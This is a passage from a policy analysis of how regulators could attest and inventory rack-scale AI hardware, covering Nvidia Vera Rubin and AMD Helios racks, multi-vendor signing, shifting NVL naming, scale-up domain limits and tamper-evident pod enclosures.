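1. The verifier picks one nonce, N, for the whole rack and sends it to a lead attester inside, which passes it to all 144 devices.
2. Each device asks the device at the other end of every link to prove its identity by signing N together with a label for that link. The result is P, a list of the device's link partners. A GPU's list should contain 36 switch chips and one CPU. A switch chip's list should contain 72 GPUs.
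3. Each device measures its own firmware and settings, which gives M. For a switch chip this would include how the operator has partitioned the rack. It then signs N, M and P together and sends the signed report to the lead attester.
4. The lead attester bundles the reports, signs the bundle and sends it to the verifier.
5. The verifier checks every signature against the maker's certificates and every nonce against N. It compares each M with the reference values, and the set of keys with the inventory. It also checks that the partner lists agree, so that a switch chip lists a GPU whenever that GPU lists the switch chip.

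Each device signs all three values together so that an operator can't combine the measurements from one round with the partner list from another. The lead attester needs only limited trust. It can't forge another device's report because it doesn't have that device's key, and if it dropped a report, the verifier would notice the gap by checking the inventory.

### One tray missing and one swapped

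Suppose a switch tray is missing from the rack, and someone has replaced one compute tray with another genuine Vera Rubin tray running approved firmware. The rack then lacks the switch tray's four devices and contains six that the inventory does not list, the four GPUs and two CPUs in the replacement compute tray.

| What the verifier finds | Intact rack | This rack |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signed reports | 144 | 140 |
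| Reports whose key is in the inventory | 144 | 134 |
| Reports whose key is not in the inventory | 0 | 6 |
| Inventory entries with no report | 0 | 10 |
| GPU-to-switch links that match the inventory | 2,592 | 2,176 |

A verifier that checked only signatures and firmware would pass all 140 reports it received. With the inventory, it can detect that ten devices are missing and six are new. The partner lists also show that the new devices are inside this rack, because all 32 remaining switch chips report the four foreign GPUs as neighbours.

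Suppose the owner wants to hide the swap because the original compute tray is in use in another building. It suppresses the reports of the six foreign chips and relays the nonce to the original tray, whose chips sign it. All 140 reports now carry keys from the inventory, and only the switch tray seems to be missing. But the reports from the 32 switch chips don't list the original GPUs as link partners, and the original GPUs' reports don't list those switch chips. The relay fails because 128 expected links are unconfirmed at both ends.

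The check is only as reliable as the step in which link partners identify themselves. If that step were a separate message unconnected to the data traffic, an operator might relay it too, so a sound design would tie it to the keys that encrypt the link. Even then, the verifier could detect a discrepancy but not its cause. For example, it couldn't tell from the reports whether a missing switch tray was out for repair or had been sold.

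### A rack designed to change

An honest owner would routinely cause discrepancies like these, because Nvidia designed the rack to be serviced while it runs. Nvidia says technicians can replace compute trays, switch trays, and power and cooling parts without draining the rack or interrupting active work. The rack can run partly filled, and its software reroutes traffic when a switch goes offline. Operators can also update the switches' software while the switches are in service.

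The same overview states that a compute tray must go offline for maintenance. This is consistent with the previous statement if only that tray's four GPUs stop and the rest of the rack keeps running, although a job using all 72 GPUs would have to adapt. Tray maintenance is now very quick. The Decoder reported in March that tray assembly time had fallen from nearly two hours to five minutes, and by July Nvidia claimed one minute, far less than an inspector would need to reopen a physical seal.

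Attestation at startup is therefore not enough. If a new tray joins a running rack, the other devices should not share keys with it until it has passed its own check, and the verifier needs a new composite report because the old one describes a different set of devices. A regulator must decide how long a tray may be absent before it counts as missing. Too short a limit would penalize ordinary repairs. With a long limit, an owner of 100 racks could keep one compute tray from each permanently "under repair" and have 400 GPUs, more than five racks' worth, that no report covers.

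A failure rate recorded on ordinary servers implies about one hardware interruption per rack per month. If one in four of those ended with a new compute tray, three of the 18 trays would have been replaced after a year, and 18 of the 144 keys in the example would no longer match the original inventory. After four years, most of the compute trays could be replacements. Technicians can also replace parts inside a tray, since the network cards and CPU memory are separate modules.

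A rack's identity should probably rest on its history. Each repair would produce a new version of the inventory, listing the keys removed and added and including a fingerprint of the previous version. The rack would remain the same rack as long as that chain had no gaps. Registries likewise use records to identify aircraft and ships that outlive many of their parts. The cabinet is a poor basis for identity because the steel has no key and does no computing, and the original set of keys would be too strict a test because the first repair would end the rack's existence.

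Someone has to sign each new version of the rack's record, and a regulator wouldn't want the owner to do it. Nvidia says that more than 80 partners make or support equipment built on this rack design, so several companies might need the authority to sign, and each of their signing keys would be worth stealing. The record also has to track parts that are removed. A compute tray holds one eighteenth of the rack's GPUs and may need only a small repair to work again after it is taken out. Unless its removal leads to an entry in another rack's inventory or a record of its return or destruction, the history won't show where the tray went.

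### Whom the protection serves

Nvidia designed confidential computing for a customer who rents a machine and doesn't trust the company that runs it. In Hopper's white paper, Nertney lists the main goals as keeping the host from reading or altering a tenant's code and data. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia promises protection from other tenants and from the cloud provider. In a governance check, by contrast, an outside verifier has to doubt the owner or the tenant, which are often the same company.

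The clearest example is Confidential Bare Metal, a mode Nvidia announced on 21 October. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, it lets frontier model developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud providers or other companies. Super Protocol adds that the tenant has to build and harden the operating system and the rest of the software itself. In its documentation, Nvidia places the infrastructure owner outside the trust boundary and states that the tenant's host software and administrators "remain trusted". That is sensible for an AI developer that wants protection from the infrastructure owner, but using the mode to check whether the developer itself is keeping to a limit on training would mean trusting the developer.

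Nvidia also offers confidential virtual machines and containers, which isolate the workload from the host's privileged software. A regulator could in principle use the same isolation to oversee a company, by requiring it to train inside a protected environment with an agreed program that counts the computation. Nvidia doesn't claim this use. It says that confidential computing does not certify a workload by itself and tells customers to check the full system with their own compliance teams.

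Scale is also a problem for the reversed arrangement. Nvidia projects that training a ten-trillion-parameter model in one month would take 16,000 Rubin GPUs, or about 222 racks. A program that counts computation in one rack would count less than half a per cent of the run, so the regulator would need evidence that all 222 racks were working on the same job. ConnectX-9 network cards can encrypt the traffic between racks, but they are outside the NVLink connections within each rack.

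A tenant can also withhold its model or data if the check fails, because it runs the check before releasing them. A regulator has nothing comparable to withhold, since the owner already has the machine, the model and the electricity. A failed regulatory check would therefore need some other consequence, such as a fine or the expiry of an operating licence.

The owner's physical control of the machine matters most, because Nvidia's protections are not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. Nertney lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" as outside the scope of Hopper's design. Nvidia kept the exclusion for Blackwell and has not withdrawn it in its description of Vera Rubin.

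Nertney also excludes denial of service, which has different consequences for a regulator than for a tenant. If the host cuts off the machine, the tenant loses service, but Nertney notes that the tenant's keys are lost when the GPU resets, which protects the data. The regulator, meanwhile, can no longer get a response from the rack. The owner can cause this by pulling a cable, and there will often be an innocent explanation, since the rack is designed to run with trays missing.

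## AMD Helios: a rack built from several makers' parts

Nvidia designs almost every chip that attests in its racks, so a verifier can trace the signatures to one company. AMD designed its 72-GPU rack, Helios, and most of the chips in it, but Broadcom makes the switch chips, other companies build and sell the finished machines, and large customers may alter the design. A regulator would have to decide whose signature to accept for each part and who is responsible for the whole rack.

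### What is in the rack

AMD says a Helios rack has six switch trays and 18 compute trays, and that each compute tray has four MI455X GPUs and one EPYC "Venice" CPU. According to StorageReview's *AMD MI455X and Helios*, each compute tray in the reference design also has 12 Vulcano network adapters for traffic to other racks and one Salina data processing unit for the ordinary data-centre network.

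The GPUs exchange data through UALink over Ethernet (UALoE). UALink is an open specification from an industry consortium that lets one accelerator read and write another's memory. Each switch tray holds two Broadcom Tomahawk 6 chips, which cloud companies also use in ordinary Ethernet networks. Every GPU has 36 links, three to each of the 12 switch chips.

The cabinet follows Open Rack Wide, a standard that Meta brought to the Open Compute Project, a group of companies that share data-centre hardware designs. The cabinet is 1.2 metres wide and 1.3 metres deep. One compute tray weighs 77 kilograms, so it would be harder to remove unnoticed than a single chip.

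AMD's product page *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure* describes Helios as "a reference design, not a product for sale". Manufacturers build their own versions, and large cloud companies can adapt the design to their buildings. HPE worked with Broadcom on a Helios switch, according to Converge Digest's *AMD and HPE team on open rack scale Helios architecture*. AMI, a firmware company, markets startup firmware and rack-management software for AMD's new EPYC systems.

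Customers can fit any Venice CPU, add memory, replace the management software, or use two network adapters per GPU instead of three. Two racks that both go by the name Helios could therefore differ by 72 adapters and run firmware from different companies. The main chips of the reference design are these:

| Chip | Number per rack | Designer |
|---|---|---|
| MI455X GPU | 72 | AMD |
| Venice CPU | 18 | AMD |
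| Vulcano network adapter | 216 | AMD |
| Salina data processing unit | 18 | AMD |
| Tomahawk 6 switch chip | 12 | Broadcom |
| Total | 336 | |

AMD designed 324 of the 336 chips, so the rack is less mixed than its marketing suggests. But the other 12, the switch chips, are essential. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios Architecture Deep Dive*, even two GPUs in the same tray can reach each other over the fast network only through a switch.

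### When customers could get it

Reports on availability conflict. The Next Web's *AMD's Helios puts 72 GPUs and 31 terabytes of HBM4* (2026) reported that engineering samples were due in the second half of 2026 and that mass production would start in the second quarter of 2027. But at the launch in July, AMD said Helios was already in full production and would ship within months, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). AMD also told ServeTheHome that the first production racks would reach customers in the third quarter, with output growing through the second half of 2027.

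The later schedule is probably out of date. The Next Web gives the GPU's memory bandwidth as 19.6 terabytes per second, but AMD launched it at 23.3, so the article seems to rely on information from before the launch. On 3 November AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that the company had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter and that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first racks online. She expected HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro to begin shipping in the fourth quarter. Kovar (2026) reports her remarks in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*.

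According to AMD, a few very large customers had Helios by autumn 2026, and other buyers had to wait for the manufacturers. Several of those first customers develop the kind of models a regulator would most want to watch, and they have the engineers to modify the blueprint.

### What AMD documents and what it only claims

AMD's white paper on the MI455X gives the most specific account of the rack's security. The GPU has a root of trust in its silicon and supports SPDM, the protocol that Nvidia's devices use for attestation. It also supports a trusted execution environment, and a virtual machine that spans several GPUs does not have to trust the host's operating system. Each GPU's UALoE interface has a unit that can encrypt traffic with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects alterations.

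In a brochure, AMD (2026) adds that devices have identities based on DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a standard from the Trusted Computing Group. When a DICE device starts, it combines a secret unique to the chip with a fingerprint of the first changeable firmware, and derives a key from the result. Changing that firmware changes the key, and with it the device's identity. Keys for later stages of firmware also change when that firmware changes. A rack inventory therefore has to list a key that survives ordinary updates, or a legitimate update could make a genuine GPU look like one that doesn't belong in the rack. The brochure doesn't specify which key a verifier would see.

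Other claims are less detailed. On its product page, AMD promises "continuous attestation at every layer" without saying how often it happens, which layers it covers or who does the checking. In its launch statement, AMD (2026) mentions "defense-in-depth rack-scale security features" without describing them. Supermicro advertises hardware-rooted security at every layer of its own version, also without details. "Every layer" should include the Broadcom switches, but AMD does not explain on the product page or in the brochure how a switch tray attests.

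The brochure also advertises "universal link encryption", while AMD's white paper calls the encryption between GPUs optional. Both can be true if every link supports encryption and the operator chooses whether to turn it on. A tenant can ask its cloud provider to do so, but a regulator would need a signed measurement to include the setting, and AMD's public claims don't make clear whether it is included.

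StorageReview reports that AMD supports customer-owned keys for this encryption. This helps customers keep their data from other tenants, but it may weaken a regulator's evidence that a particular genuine GPU is at the other end of an encrypted link. An owner who chooses the key and can read it could load it into another device and impersonate a GPU.

AMD's Fabric Manager comes closest to providing evidence of how the rack is wired. It discovers the 72 GPUs, checks the cabling for assembly mistakes and divides the rack into virtual pods. Three copies run on the switch trays' management processors, so the software survives the loss of one tray. AMD says the software detects and logs every rerouting of traffic. Nvidia's documented switch-tray reports include no comparable information about cables. But the Fabric Manager is a maintenance tool operated by the rack's owner, who could alter the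 software or its log. A regulator could use its findings if a root of trust measured the Fabric Manager and a key beyond the owner's reach signed the results. AMD has not announced such an arrangement.

Virtual pods also limit what a tenant can learn. AMD says that a pod can have from four to 72 GPUs and that its trays need not be adjacent. A tenant that attests an eight-GPU pod learns nothing about the other 64 GPUs, so a regulator would need evidence from a layer below the pods.

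To check even one Helios GPU, an outsider needs AMD's certificates, the fingerprints of approved firmware and a way to send the GPU a nonce. The brochure, product page and launch statement present attestation as a feature, but they supply none of these and describe no procedure an outsider could follow. AMD may give these items to customers or publish them separately.

### Checking reports from several makers together

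Several open standards help a verifier deal with parts from more than one maker. One of them, SPDM, defines the messages, so a verifier can query an AMD GPU and another company's switch in the same way if both support it. SPDM also labels measurements by type, such as firmware or configuration. But each maker decides what goes into a measurement, and the protocol does not supply the correct value to check it against.

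The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM), developed at the IETF, is a format for publishing those values. A maker publishes a signed file that identifies a component and lists the measurements it should return. A verifier could load AMD's file and the switch maker's file into the same program and compare each report with the matching entry. Nvidia already shares reference values for its network devices in this format. CoRIM can also record which components belong to a larger group, so an assembler could in principle use it to describe a rack.

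Caliptra is an open-source design for a root of trust inside the chip, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Any chip maker can build it into its products, so roots of trust from different makers can behave alike. It measures firmware at startup and derives DICE keys. Inspectors can read the design, but they can't tell from it whether the factory followed it, and Caliptra covers only a small part of the chip. AMD's brochure does not mention Caliptra, and the use of DICE does not prove that the MI455X contains it.

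Even together, these standards have the same gap as Nvidia's switch-tray reports, because valid responses from a GPU and a switch tray don't show that a cable joins them. The standards provide formats for composite evidence, but someone still has to produce the inventory and the evidence from the links.

They also leave the verifier to set the policy. AMD can say which firmware is genuine, but a regulator may want to reject a genuine version with a known flaw. The verifier must choose which makers' root certificates to accept, and must monitor every maker's list of revoked certificates.

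The switch software complicates verification because it is based on SONiC, an open-source operating system for network switches, and a large customer may run its own build, whose fingerprint is not in any reference file. Because the code is open, the regulator could compile it and calculate the fingerprint itself instead of relying on the customer. This works only if compiling the same code always produces an identical file, which the developers would have to ensure.

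### Who could sign for the rack

AMD is the obvious signer for its own 324 chips because it controls their certificates. Su told analysts that AMD knows which data centres and locations its planned GPU deployments are going to. But AMD does not assemble the customer's rack, so it can't know from its own work which 72 GPUs ended up in it.

Broadcom could certify the 12 switch chips, but not the tray's management processor and software, which come from other companies. HPE or another tray maker would have to sign for those.

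The assembler is the first company to see all 24 trays in one frame, so it is best placed at that point to run the cabling check, read the device keys and sign the first inventory. But its record of the rack goes out of date at the first repair. A cloud company that adapts the blueprint may also direct the assembly itself, in which case the assembler is not independent of the owner.

The operator knows the rack best after delivery because its technicians replace the trays, but it also has the strongest motive to hide a missing one. Its signature is still useful as a declaration. If the operator signs an inventory that lists a tray and an inspector later finds that tray in another building, the regulator has proof of a false statement and doesn't have to argue about whether someone forgot to update a record.

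An independent body could keep the register. The assembler would submit the first inventory, and the operator would submit each later change. Before countersigning, the body would check the keys against the makers' certificates and against the inventories of other racks. Most of this could happen remotely, but signatures based only on remote evidence would need occasional visits to back them up.

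The body might also install its own certificate in each GPU, as a regulator perhaps could in the spare slots of Nvidia's BlueField-3. AMD has not said whether the MI455X has such slots.

The best division of responsibility is probably for makers to certify their chips, the assembler to sign the first layout, the operator to declare each change, and an independent body to countersign every version. This requires more paperwork than trusting AMD alone, but AMD can't supply the missing information about the finished rack.

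### One supplier or several

Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* summarises the usual commercial argument that an open design lets buyers choose among suppliers and depend less on one company's technology. Published specifications also matter for governance, because they let outside engineers study how the parts connect and build their own test equipment. More than one company can make a compatible tray, so a dispute with one assembler need not stop a country's repairs.

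Publishing a link's specification does not reveal the circuits of the MI455X or the Tomahawk 6, so an inspector would have to take both largely on trust. Having more suppliers also does not solve the problem of trust between rival states, because AMD, Broadcom, HPE, Dell and Supermicro are all American companies. Lenovo is Chinese, but as an assembler it would not control the keys inside AMD's chips.

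With a single vendor, a regulator has one company to question and one set of reference values. When a flaw appears, that company can fix the firmware and revoke certificates across the rack, whereas AMD, Broadcom and a tray maker could each blame the others for a failed check. But the single vendor could also certify a fake device or refuse its verification service to a customer or a country, and no second signer could object. A mistake in its factory could affect every rack it had supplied.

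Spreading the signatures among companies does not necessarily reduce that risk, because it creates more places to attack. Suppose, for illustration, that each company has an independent 2% chance per year of losing control of a signing key. If a rack depends on five companies that sign for different parts, the chance that at least one loses a key is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%, against 2% for a single vendor. The damage would be narrower, though, because a thief with the switch maker's key could not forge a GPU.

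The risk falls only when two parties have to sign the same statement. If forging a GPU's entry required the keys of both AMD and an independent registrar, the chance of losing both in a year would be 0.04%. Having several suppliers does not lower the risk for Helios, because each supplier vouches for its own parts. A registrar's countersignature would lower it equally on Helios and on a rack made entirely by Nvidia.

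## Domains of 576 accelerators: when the unit outgrows the rack

In Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 and AMD's Helios, the fast network ends at the edge of the rack, so each rack is one scale-up domain of 72 accelerators. Nvidia plans domains of 144, 576 and 1,152 accelerators, and the two largest would each fill eight racks. Nvidia's names for these machines changed meaning between 2025 and 2026, so a rule that had used one of them would now set a different limit from the one intended.

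### Dies, packages and racks

Each GPU in a tray is a package that holds one or more dies (single pieces of silicon) together with memory. Chip factories can print only a limited area of silicon in one exposure, so designers who want a bigger GPU put several full-size dies in one package. Blackwell and Rubin GPUs have two dies each, and Rubin Ultra, a larger GPU that Nvidia plans to sell after Rubin, has four.

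The 72 in the name GB300 NVL72 counts GPU packages. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said at the company's GTC conference in March 2025 that the number would count dies from Rubin onwards. The Vera Rubin rack therefore became the NVL144, although Data Center Dynamics pointed out that it had the same number of GPUs as its predecessor. SemiAnalysis, a firm of chip-industry analysts, predicted that the change would be "annoying for everyone to understand".

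The name NVL576 also came from counting dies. In 2025 it meant a single rack of the new Kyber design, with 144 Rubin Ultra packages of four dies each. Data Center Dynamics reported that Huang said this rack would have 2.5 million parts and draw 600 kilowatts. A GB300 rack needs at most 142 kilowatts. Nvidia planned to launch the Kyber rack in the second half of 2027. At an Open Compute Project event later in 2025, Nvidia was still presenting Kyber as its route to 576 GPUs, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Unveils Development On 'Kyber' Rack-Scale Generation*.

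By January 2026 Nvidia was again naming its systems by the number of GPU packages, so the Vera Rubin NVL144 became the Vera Rubin NVL72, with the same 72 GPUs. In March Nvidia gave the name NVL576 to a different machine, which joins eight racks of 72 Rubin Ultra GPUs in one NVLink domain and has four times as many dies as the 2025 machine of that name. Nvidia renamed the Kyber rack, which still has 144 packages, the NVL144, previously the Vera Rubin rack's name. For Feynman, the GPU generation after Rubin, Nvidia plans to join eight Kyber racks into an NVL1152.

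| Machine | Racks | GPU packages | Dies | Name in 2025 | Name in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell rack (GB300) | 1 | 72 | 144 | NVL72 | NVL72 |
| Vera Rubin rack | 1 | 72 | 144 | NVL144 | NVL72 |
| Kyber rack with Rubin Ultra | 1 | 144 | 576 | NVL576 | NVL144 |
| Eight joined racks with Rubin Ultra | 8 | 576 | 2,304 | none | NVL576 |
| Eight joined Kyber racks with Feynman | 8 | 1,152 | unknown | none | NVL1152 |

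Counting racks is less simple than the "Racks" column suggests. Lockwood, who photographed the Kyber prototype at the 2025 conference, notes that a second rack stood beside it to handle power and cooling. An inspector counting cabinets would have had to decide whether the two racks were one machine or two.

### Copper, optics and a disputed schedule

Copper cables can connect GPUs at these speeds only over short distances, which is why makers pack accelerators so tightly into one rack. For the NVL576, Nvidia plans copper inside each rack and optical links between racks. It has built a working prototype, Polyphe, from GB200 racks. *Nvidia* (Patel, Xie and Nishball 2026), a SemiAnalysis review of the March announcements, reports that Polyphe uses pluggable optical modules. Patel, Xie and Nishball had earlier found a similar design uneconomic because of the cost of such modules. They think the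 product is much more likely to have optical parts built into the switch packages, and they expect Nvidia to make only small numbers for testing.

Plans for the NVL1152 are less settled. Huang told financial analysts that it would use built-in optics throughout, while Patel and colleagues expect copper to remain inside each rack. They also describe an NVL288, which would join two Kyber racks with copper. Suppliers had explored this design, but Nvidia had not announced it.

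In July 2026 SemiAnalysis said that Kyber had slipped to 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. The problem was the midplane, a hard-to-manufacture circuit board that connects the compute blades to the switch blades. SemiAnalysis expected the NVL576 to be late too, or to appear only in small numbers. It added that Nvidia had cancelled a fallback design, which joined two current racks, after cloud companies complained about its layout and the work of running it.

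Nvidia denied the Kyber delay (Tu, 2026, *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*). A week later it said "our roadmap is intact" but did not address Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). In November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, called the roadmap "on track" in the company's results announcement (Nvidia, 2026). Some delay seems more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis named a specific part that was causing trouble, while Nvidia's later assurances were general.

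Regulators therefore probably have a year or more before anyone installs an NVL576 in quantity. But Huawei's CloudMatrix384 is already a domain that spans several racks.

### A limit written in GPUs per rack

Suppose that in spring 2025 a regulator had required a permit for any rack with more than 144 GPUs, taking the number from Nvidia's name for the coming Vera Rubin rack. By Nvidia's counting at the time, Vera Rubin would have been exactly at the limit and Kyber, with 576, far above it. By Nvidia's counting in 2026, Vera Rubin has 72 GPUs and Kyber has 144, so neither would need a permit, even though Kyber has four times as many dies as Vera Rubin. The eight-rack NVL576 wouldn't need one either, because none of its racks holds more than 72 GPUs.

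A rule could define "GPU" as either a package or a die, but both definitions have weaknesses. Counting packages treats a Rubin Ultra with four dies the same as a Rubin with two. Counting dies makes the total depend on whether the designer uses a few large dies or many small ones. US export controls avoid the choice by measuring performance.

A per-rack rule causes a separate problem because racks differ in what they contain. Nvidia's March description includes a rack that can hold up to 256 Rubin GPUs in servers of eight. The servers communicate over Ethernet, so the rack contains 32 small scale-up domains. It would need a permit under the 144-GPU rule, while eight racks forming one domain of 576 would not. The Groq 3 LPX, a rack in the same family, has 256 language processing units (LPUs). Patel and colleagues say each LPU has only a fraction of a GPU's computing power, so a count of accelerators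 would make this rack look more powerful than an NVL72.

A limit on GPUs per scale-up domain would make more sense for these machines. The regulator would then have to determine where each domain ends, which depends partly on software settings, as with AMD's virtual pods.

### The same 576 GPUs on two networks

A scale-up limit would be worthwhile only if the type of network matters. A DGX SuperPOD with eight NVL72 racks has 576 GPUs, as many as an NVL576, but it joins the racks over the scale-out network. Boyle, in *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*, presents the SuperPOD as Nvidia's basic design for deploying Rubin systems.

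Nvidia gives each Rubin GPU 3.6 terabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth, or 259 terabytes per second for 72 GPUs, which Nvidia rounds to 260. As SemiAnalysis explains, Nvidia adds the two directions of its links together, while network engineers usually quote one direction. Nvidia's scale-out figure of 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU counts only one direction. It equals 0.2 terabytes per second each way, or 0.4 in both directions, which comes to 28.8 for 72 GPUs. The network inside a Vera Rubin rack is therefore about nine times as fast as the rack's connections to the outside. Leaving out the second direction of the scale-out links would wrongly give 18 times.

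AMD lists Helios at 260 terabytes per second of bandwidth inside the rack and up to 43 outside it, a ratio of about six to one. Its outside bandwidth is higher than Vera Rubin's because the reference design gives each GPU a third network adapter. A customer who fits only two per GPU would get 28.8 terabytes per second outside the rack, the same as Vera Rubin.

The effect depends on how much traffic has to leave the rack. If each of 576 GPUs sends one gigabyte to every other GPU, a pattern that resembles the exchanges in mixture-of-experts models, it sends to 71 GPUs in its own rack and 504 in the other seven, so 88% of its traffic leaves the rack. In the SuperPOD, each GPU sends those 504 gigabytes at 0.2 terabytes per second, which takes about 2.5 seconds.

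In an NVL576, all 575 gigabytes would travel over NVLink. *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises reports that the next NVLink version will keep 3.6 terabytes per second per GPU while allowing larger domains. If the links between racks are as fast as the links inside them, the exchange takes about 0.32 seconds, an eighth of the time. Nvidia's March description gives no figure for the bandwidth between racks, so the real gap may be smaller. In training, the waiting that Devraj and colleagues measured would also reduce the advantage.

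The two machines could have identical GPUs and fill the same number of cabinets, so a regulator who counted GPUs or cabinets would treat them as equal. The same confusion is possible at the next size up. Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD has 40 racks and 1,152 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill 16 NVL72 racks, each a separate domain. An NVL1152 would put the same number of GPUs in a single domain.

Published bandwidth is also an unstable basis for a rule. In 2025 Nvidia announced 1.5 petabytes per second of NVLink bandwidth for the Kyber rack. The per-GPU figure Patel and colleagues give for the 2026 version implies about 0.52 petabytes per second for the whole rack, roughly a third as much.

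### Training runs cross the boundary either way

A training run can span many domains even if the connection between them is slow. Engineers keep the most frequent exchanges, such as those of tensor parallelism, among GPUs in the same domain and let the less frequent ones cross the scale-out network. The run of 16,000 Rubin GPUs that Nvidia projects for a ten-trillion-parameter model would need 28 domains of 576. A limit on domain size might make some runs slower and more expensive, but it would not cap the computation used to train a model.

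A model can use two racks to answer a single question. Nvidia designed the LPX rack to work with an NVL72. In one arrangement that Patel and colleagues describe, the NVL72's GPUs run attention, the part of the model that relates each word to the earlier text, and the LPX's LPUs run the feed-forward layers, which need less memory. The racks exchange intermediate results over Ethernet for each new word or word fragment. Even a complete and accurate attestation report from the NVL72 would then cover only part of the program that produced the answer.

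In its overview of the Rubin platform, Nvidia now describes the whole data centre, rather than the rack, as the natural unit. That is a marketing claim, but it fits how customers use the machines. A regulator interested in training runs would have to combine evidence from many racks or domains with records of which job each one was running.

### Attesting a fabric across several racks

A signed inventory of one cabinet would cover only an eighth of an NVL576, so a verifier would need to attest the fabric (the switches and links that join the GPUs).

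The composite report for a single rack relies on each device listing the devices it is linked to. Nvidia plans two layers of switching for the NVL576. If GPUs connect only to the switches in their own rack, and these connect to a second layer that joins the racks, a GPU's list would be the same whether its rack stood alone or belonged to a 576-GPU domain. So the switch chips would also have to list the other switches they are linked to. With 144 devices per rack, as in the Vera Rubin example, eight racks would produce 1,152 reports, plus one from every switch in the second layer, and all of them would have to include the same nonce.

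Two chips joined by a short copper link have to be in the same cabinet or in neighbouring ones. Optical fibre carries signals much further, so the racks of one domain could be in separate rooms. A list of link partners would still prove that the devices are connected, but it would give little information about where they are.

Fibres are also easier to rearrange than trays. Depending on how Nvidia builds the second layer, an operator might be able to move a rack from one domain to another by plugging its fibres into different switches. An inventory would then have to be kept for each domain and record each rack that joins or leaves. Otherwise an owner could attest the same rack as part of two domains on different days.

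### Fewer and larger units

An inspector has fewer units to count when each unit is larger. Nvidia is working with Noetra, a Japanese company, on a site with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, where the number of units would depend heavily on the unit chosen.

| GPUs per unit | Units at a site of 27,500 GPUs | One unit as a share of the site |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 382 | 0.3% |
| 144 | 191 | 0.5% |
| 576 | 48 | 2.1% |
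| 1,152 | 24 | 4.2% |

Larger units are also harder to hide. If Rubin Ultra packages draw as much power as they do in the 600-kilowatt Kyber design, a domain of 576 would need about 2.4 megawatts. Eight racks as heavy as the Vera Rubin NVL72 would weigh about 14.5 tonnes. A buyer could not install such a machine in an ordinary office, and a smuggler would struggle to move it as one consignment. Still, many ordinary data centres use more than 2.4 megawatts, so its power use would not reveal it.

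These advantages last only while the domain stays whole. Nvidia also plans to sell Rubin Ultra in single racks of 72 accelerators, so a rack taken from a domain of 576 would probably still be useful, perhaps after some modification. It would lose its fast connection to the other seven racks but keep all of its computing power. Diverters could therefore take one rack, or a few trays, instead of the whole domain that the regulator was counting.

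A coarse unit also makes errors and penalties larger. If a regulator miscounts one domain of 576 at the Japanese site, its total is wrong by 2%, compared with 0.3% if it miscounts one rack. If the penalty for a failed check applied to the whole unit, a dispute over one tray of four GPUs could stop all 576 in the domain.

An inspector who counts by domain can still spread the search across domains. Suppose the owner has emptied all eight racks of one of the 48 domains but left the cabinets standing, and an inspector has time to open 40 cabinets. Opening every cabinet in five randomly chosen domains gives about a 10% chance of finding an empty one, while opening one cabinet in each of 40 randomly chosen domains gives an 83% chance. Both plans take about the same effort if the inspector knows which cabinets belong to which domain.

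Nvidia is also developing a physical unit larger than the rack. In October 2026, *NVIDIA Introduces DSX POD AI Factories* announced DSX POD, a design for complete Vera Rubin installations in containers. Partners such as Dell and Foxconn are to connect the racks to one another and test the system before shipping it, with deliveries planned for early 2027. Just before shipment would be a convenient time for a regulator to register the devices and the cabling between racks, because all the equipment is in a factory and the customer does not yet control it. But Nvidia also says that the containers cut installation at a prepared site from six months to as little as 14 days, so authorities that rely on spotting construction work would have much less time to do so.

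## Proposals to enclose a rack and show when it has been opened

Registering a machine at the factory gives a regulator a record of what was inside when it shipped. To know what is inside a year later, the regulator has to inspect the machine or have evidence that nobody has opened it since. Researchers have proposed several kinds of enclosure to provide that evidence. All of them have to work with racks that Nvidia and AMD designed so that technicians can swap trays quickly and often.

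### A pod with a recorded entrance

In a July 2025 Oxford report, Harack and colleagues propose enclosing "pods", groups of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together to train or run a model, such as Nvidia's 72-GPU rack. The models that most need governing do not fit on one chip, and developers tend to organize their work around the machines they can buy. A pod is therefore a natural place to check a claim about a training step or an exchange with a user.

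Inspectors would examine the pod's hardware when it is installed, and sensors would then watch for interference. The report suggests leaving at least a few feet between the pod and other equipment, which makes it harder to eavesdrop on stray signals. Traffic with the rest of the data centre would pass through a gateway machine, and the checking would go roughly like this:

1. The gateway keeps a full copy of the data that enters or leaves. The copy stays with the owner.
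2. For each piece of data it computes a cryptographic commitment and sends this to the verifier. A commitment is a short fingerprint that does not reveal the data, but that the owner cannot later match to different data.
3. When the time comes for a check, the owner takes the copies, encrypted, to a data centre on neutral ground that both sides have inspected.
4. A program there confirms that the copies match the commitments and tests them against the agreed rule. Both sides learn the result, and the facility deletes the data.

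The amount of data is a problem. Nvidia says a Vera Rubin rack can send 14.4 terabytes per second to other racks. At that speed, a gateway that copied traffic in only one direction would fill about 1.2 million terabytes of storage a day. Harack and colleagues accept that recording all traffic between chips in a pod is impractical, and they leave open whether a gateway could commit to whole files instead of individual packets. They also cite calculations that running a trained model takes little outside bandwidth. A gateway is therefore much more plausible for a rack that answers users' questions than for one of the 222 racks in a large training run.

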